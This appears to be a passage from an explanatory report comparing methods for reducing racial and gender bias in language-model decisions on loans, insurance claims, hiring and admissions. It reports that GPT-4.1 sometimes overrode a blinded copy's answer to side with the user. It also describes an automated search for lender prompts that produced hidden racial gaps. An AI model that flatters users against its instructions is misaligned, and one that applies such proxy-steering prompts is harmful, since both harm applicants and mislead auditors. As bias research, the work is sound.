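The guarantee covers only what the redaction removed, and a college or neighbourhood may still reveal race. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five downloadable models to suggest mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. When the prompt stated race, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more on average. Other prompts instead named the applicant's university, which was either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where under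 1% of students are Black. The models charged Howard graduates 1 to 16 basis points more. One model, Command R, changed its rate for 51% of the profiles when the university changed and for 35% when the stated race changed. Nearly all of Brigham Young's students are Mormons, so the models may also have been reacting to religion.

### Whether a missing attribute is neutral

Redaction could also fail if models treat people of unstated gender differently from everyone else. Huang, Shamim and colleagues, mainly at UNSW Sydney and McGill University, tested this on car insurance claims in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The paper lists no journal, and a consulting firm, Charles River Associates, hosts a copy, so it is best treated as a working paper.

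Huang and colleagues gave six models 1,388 claims, each with a photograph of the damage and details such as the car's value. The gender field read "Male", "Female", "Non-binary" or "Not Specified". Half the prompts also gave a name, always James for men, Mary for women, Alex for non-binary claimants and Taylor for "Not Specified". Half included a short description of the accident that didn't mention gender. These combinations produced 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations. The models judged how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay.

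The table lists all nine statistically significant gaps. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had none.

| Model | Prompt included | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Name and description | "Not Specified" received $157 more than women and $142 more than non-binary claimants |
| GPT-4o | Name only | "Not Specified" received $147 more than men, $288 more than women and $242 more than non-binary claimants; men received $128 more than women |
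| GPT-4o | Description only | Non-binary claimants received $236 more than men |
| GPT-5 | Name only | "Not Specified" received $136 more than men |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Description only | 91.2% of non-binary claims were eligible, against 89.4% for "Not Specified" |

Huang and colleagues conclude that bias is concentrated among non-binary and "Not Specified" claimants, because eight of the nine gaps involve one or both groups. But five of the six possible pairs of gender values also include at least one of these groups, so 7.5 of the nine gaps would involve them if the gaps fell evenly across the pairs. The gaps are more clearly concentrated in GPT-4o, which accounts for seven of them.

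Some of the gaps may be due to chance. The researchers ran 18 sets of 24 tests and corrected for multiple testing within each set, so about one set would produce a significant result even if no model were biased. The single results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be false positives. Huang and colleagues say that a stricter correction leaves their conclusions unchanged, but three of the nine gaps don't pass it. One of these is GPT-4o's preference for non-binary claimants over men. Their claim that GPT-4o switches to favouring non-binary claimants when the name is removed depends on that gap.

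"Not Specified" claimants did better in six of the seven gaps that involve them, but in all six the prompt also gave the name Taylor, which no other group had. This could mean that a missing gender isn't always neutral, or that the models were responding to the name. Without a name, "Not Specified" claimants did not differ significantly from men or women in any of the six models. That result is reassuring, and leaving out the name is closer to what an insurer that redacts its files would do. But smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. The one significant gap in GPT-4o's payments without a name has a margin of error of about $150 either way.

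The researchers never deleted the gender field. A model can infer from "Gender: Not Specified" that someone left a question unanswered, but it can't infer this from a file without that line. They could compare the two versions to test whether the difference affects the model's decisions.

The effect of redaction also depends on whether it applies to everyone. If an insurer deletes gender from every claim, a model that pays more when gender is missing will pay everyone more, which costs the insurer money but creates no gap between men and women. If claimants can choose whether to state their gender, the model will pay more to those who don't.

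### A copy that hasn't seen the attribute

Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a software tool for putting questions to a fresh copy of the same model. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the full scenario, including race and gender.
2. It writes a new prompt, ideally with those details removed, and sends it through the tool.
3. A copy with no access to the original conversation answers that prompt.
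4. The first model reads the copy's answer and then gives its own.

According to its description, the tool could test how the model would respond without the previous context. Nobody told the models to use it, and they usually didn't. The table shows how often they used it and how often their prompts to it contained gendered pronouns.

| Instruction | Used the tool, GPT-4.1 | Used the tool, Qwen | Gendered pronouns, GPT-4.1 | Gendered pronouns, Qwen |
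|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Do not discriminate | 0% | 1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% | 33% | 78% |
| What if you didn't know them? | 35% | 8% | 18% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 never included the person's race or gender in these prompts. Qwen included race in 7% to 8% of them and gender in 10% to 16%. Some prompts also described the case but left out the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

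Multiplying the figures roughly estimates how often the method worked without help. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 sent a prompt free of gendered pronouns in about 16% of cases (0.24 × 0.67), and Qwen did so in about 7%. The share of fully usable prompts must be lower, because some had other faults.

To see what the models would do with a good redaction, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently used the tool correctly and the copy had replied "Yes" or "No". They then combined the results for the two replies:

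p(yes) = p(copy says yes) × p(yes, given the copy's yes) + p(copy says no) × p(yes, given the copy's no)

Suppose the blinded copy has a 40% chance of answering "yes", and the model repeats the copy's answer 95% of the time. The model's chance of answering "yes" is then 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 41%, almost the same as the copy's.

Christian and Mazor report that both models overwhelmingly followed the copy, but don't give a percentage for the race and gender cases. Under all three instructions, the models' answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction and no tool, and no longer significantly favoured any group. When the prompt contained no instruction about bias, the models still mostly followed the copy, but less often. An instruction may therefore help alongside a blinded copy even where it fails by itself.

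In disputes where the model had to side with the user or the other party, Qwen followed the blinded copy in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. GPT-4.1 did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%), so some bias towards the user remained. Christian and Mazor call this knowing bias, because the model had the blinded answer and overrode it. A preference for agreeing with the user could produce the same pattern without anything like intent.

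An employer that can reliably redact files could send the redacted versions straight to a model, without involving an unblinded one. The blinded copy is more useful when the attribute comes up in the middle of a long conversation, or when nobody can prepare the file in advance. It also gives auditors a record of the copy's prompt and answer, so they can check whether the first model overrode that answer. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show as much. Using the copy takes longer and raises computing costs.

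Christian and Mazor also suggest a variant in which the model redacts the conversation and continues from the edited version. No unblinded model could then override the answer, but the result would depend entirely on the redaction, which the two models did badly.

### Activation editing

Activation editing leaves the prompt alone and changes how the model represents it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that differs between groups and set it to a neutral value. For race, the steps at each layer are:

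1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot product r·u measures how far r lies along u.
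4. While the model judges a real application, replace each list of activations v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose one group's average lies at 5 along u and the other's at 1, so the midpoint is 3. An applicant at 4.6 moves down by 1.6, and one at 1.3 moves up by 1.7. Both end at 3, and the rest of their activations stay the same. Karvonen and Marks found a second direction, for gender, and subtracted both corrections at every word fragment and layer.

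They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero, though simpler, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value the model normally produces, whereas the midpoint is between two ordinary ones.

The edit worked on all four downloadable models tested. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5 with the long text about Meta, with a General Motors prompt that included the "top 10%" rule, and with colleges in place of names. The directions came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés, so the method didn't need examples from the task itself.

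To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit:

| Model | Loss, percentage points | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The loss hardly matters for Mistral and Gemma-2. Gemma-3 12B lost about one in 20 of its correct answers, which an employer might reasonably consider too many. In prompts where the models had little bias to begin with, the edit changed their acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points, so it didn't push decisions about all candidates towards "yes" or "no", as some instructions do.

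Every prompt still contained one of the four instructions against discrimination, so these results reflect the combined effect of the edit and an instruction. Covering age, or racial groups other than Black and white, would require finding more directions, and each extra edit might reduce accuracy.

### Race subspaces and control vectors

Other attempts to edit activations have been less successful. Nguyen and Tan looked for a set of directions, a "race subspace", in the small models Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They took two applicants with different names and replaced the part of the model's activations inside the subspace for one applicant with the same part for the other. They adjusted the subspace to make this replacement change the model's decision in the same way as swapping the names. In Gemma, the best subspaces had 500 dimensions out of 2,048 and matched the effect of a name swap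 up to 85% of the time.

One way to reduce bias is to replace each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over all races. This lowered Gemma's BiasScore, which measures how much its answers vary with the applicant's name, by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. It lowered LLaMA's by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

Even in admissions, the edit overcorrected. Gemma then admitted 57.5% of applicants with white names and 62.75% of those with Black names, so a 12-point gap in favour of white names became a 5-point gap in favour of Black names. The BiasScore doesn't reflect this reversal.

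The subspaces also transferred poorly to new prompts. The table shows what happened when Nguyen and Tan applied a subspace learned from Gemma's admissions decisions to other settings:

| New setting | BiasScore, before → after | Acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 → 2.67 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated in words | 22.32 → 4.83 | 54% → 74% |

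Only the hiring result looks like a success, but removing 500 random dimensions also lowered that score, to 3.95. With a bulleted list, Gemma rejected nearly everyone. When the prompt stated race, replacing all the activations at that layer with an average worked about as well as replacing the race subspace, so the improvement had little to do with identifying that subspace.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately tested their directions on a different kind of text. Their better results may be due to larger models, to editing every layer instead of one, or to changing two directions instead of 500. Nobody has compared the methods on the same model.

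Cook and Kazinnik used control vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to push it away from biased answers. In their mortgage experiments, the vectors reduced the gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants by 33% on average and by up to 70% in the most biased cases. They report no loss in overall performance.

On average, two-thirds of the gap remained. This may be because adding the same vector to two applicants' activations doesn't change the difference between them at that layer, so any reduction must come from how later layers respond. Karvonen and Marks's edit instead moves both applicants' activations to the same point. On average, Bowen and colleagues' instruction to "use no bias" also narrowed the gaps more than the control vectors did, though on a different model.

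Cook and Kazinnik nevertheless distrust such instructions, which they think may hide bias without removing it. Hidden bias doesn't harm an applicant who gets the same rate as everyone else, but it matters if a different prompt could bring it out.

### Race information behind even-handed decisions

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* examines this possibility. It is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers and doesn't represent the Bank's views. The main model they tested, Gemma-3-12B-IT, showed no racial gap in mortgage approvals. But the average difference between its activations for Black and white names grew through most of its 48 layers and shrank to almost nothing only in the last layer.

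The researchers tested whether this difference could affect decisions. They took 32 approved applications with white names and added a multiple of the difference to their activations, moving them towards those for Black names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost every approval into a denial. Shifting the activations for denied applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Qwen2.5-14B also reacted mainly in one direction, but its decisions changed for applications with Black names instead. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result.

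This result is less alarming given how large the change was. The natural difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produced a change about 40% of their size. At its natural size, the difference left the two groups' approval rates almost equal. A difference taken from layer 46 reversed every approval at a multiplier of only 10, but that difference was much larger before multiplication.

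As a check, the researchers repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which reversed far fewer decisions. This suggests that race matters, but the same-race differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a weaker intervention. A better comparison would use a same-race difference or a random vector scaled to the length of the between-race difference.

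A second experiment is closer to ordinary use because it changed only the prompt. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the lender's instructions to lower the approval rate for applicants with Black names while keeping the rate for applicants with white names steady. None of the most effective prompts mentioned race. Under the top one, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with white names and 10.0% of otherwise identical ones with Black names. That prompt and the second most effective one instructed the model to consider how well the applicant's name and location matched those of past borrowers. Two prompts that didn't mention names produced smaller gaps, of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points.

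These prompts came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a lender would write one by accident. But some of their themes, such as fitting an established pattern, could plausibly appear in a real lending policy. A model that passes a test with one prompt may therefore fail with another, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added text about a company. Removing the applicants' names would prevent this particular failure, because the paired applications would then be identical.

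### What each method requires

The methods can be combined. A bank running a downloadable model could redact its files, edit the activations to reduce the influence of any remaining proxies, and keep an instruction in the prompt. A small employer using a commercial chatbot can't edit the activations, because vendors don't give customers access to them.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Who can apply it |
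|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore | A sentence or two in the prompt, and a comparison run without it | The attribute stays in the input, and the effect varies with the model and the rest of the prompt | Anyone who writes the prompt |
| Redaction | A reliable way to find every mention of the attribute | Proxies, and facts that are misleading without the attribute | Whoever prepares the file, with any model |
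| Blinded copy | A tool for querying a fresh copy, a correct redaction and extra computing time | Proxies, leaked pronouns, and cases where the model doesn't use the copy or overrides it | Developers with ordinary access to a model |
| Activation editing | Access to the model's activations, example texts for each group, and tests on the actual prompts | Groups nobody has found a direction for, and information outside the edited directions | The model's developer, or anyone running a downloadable model |
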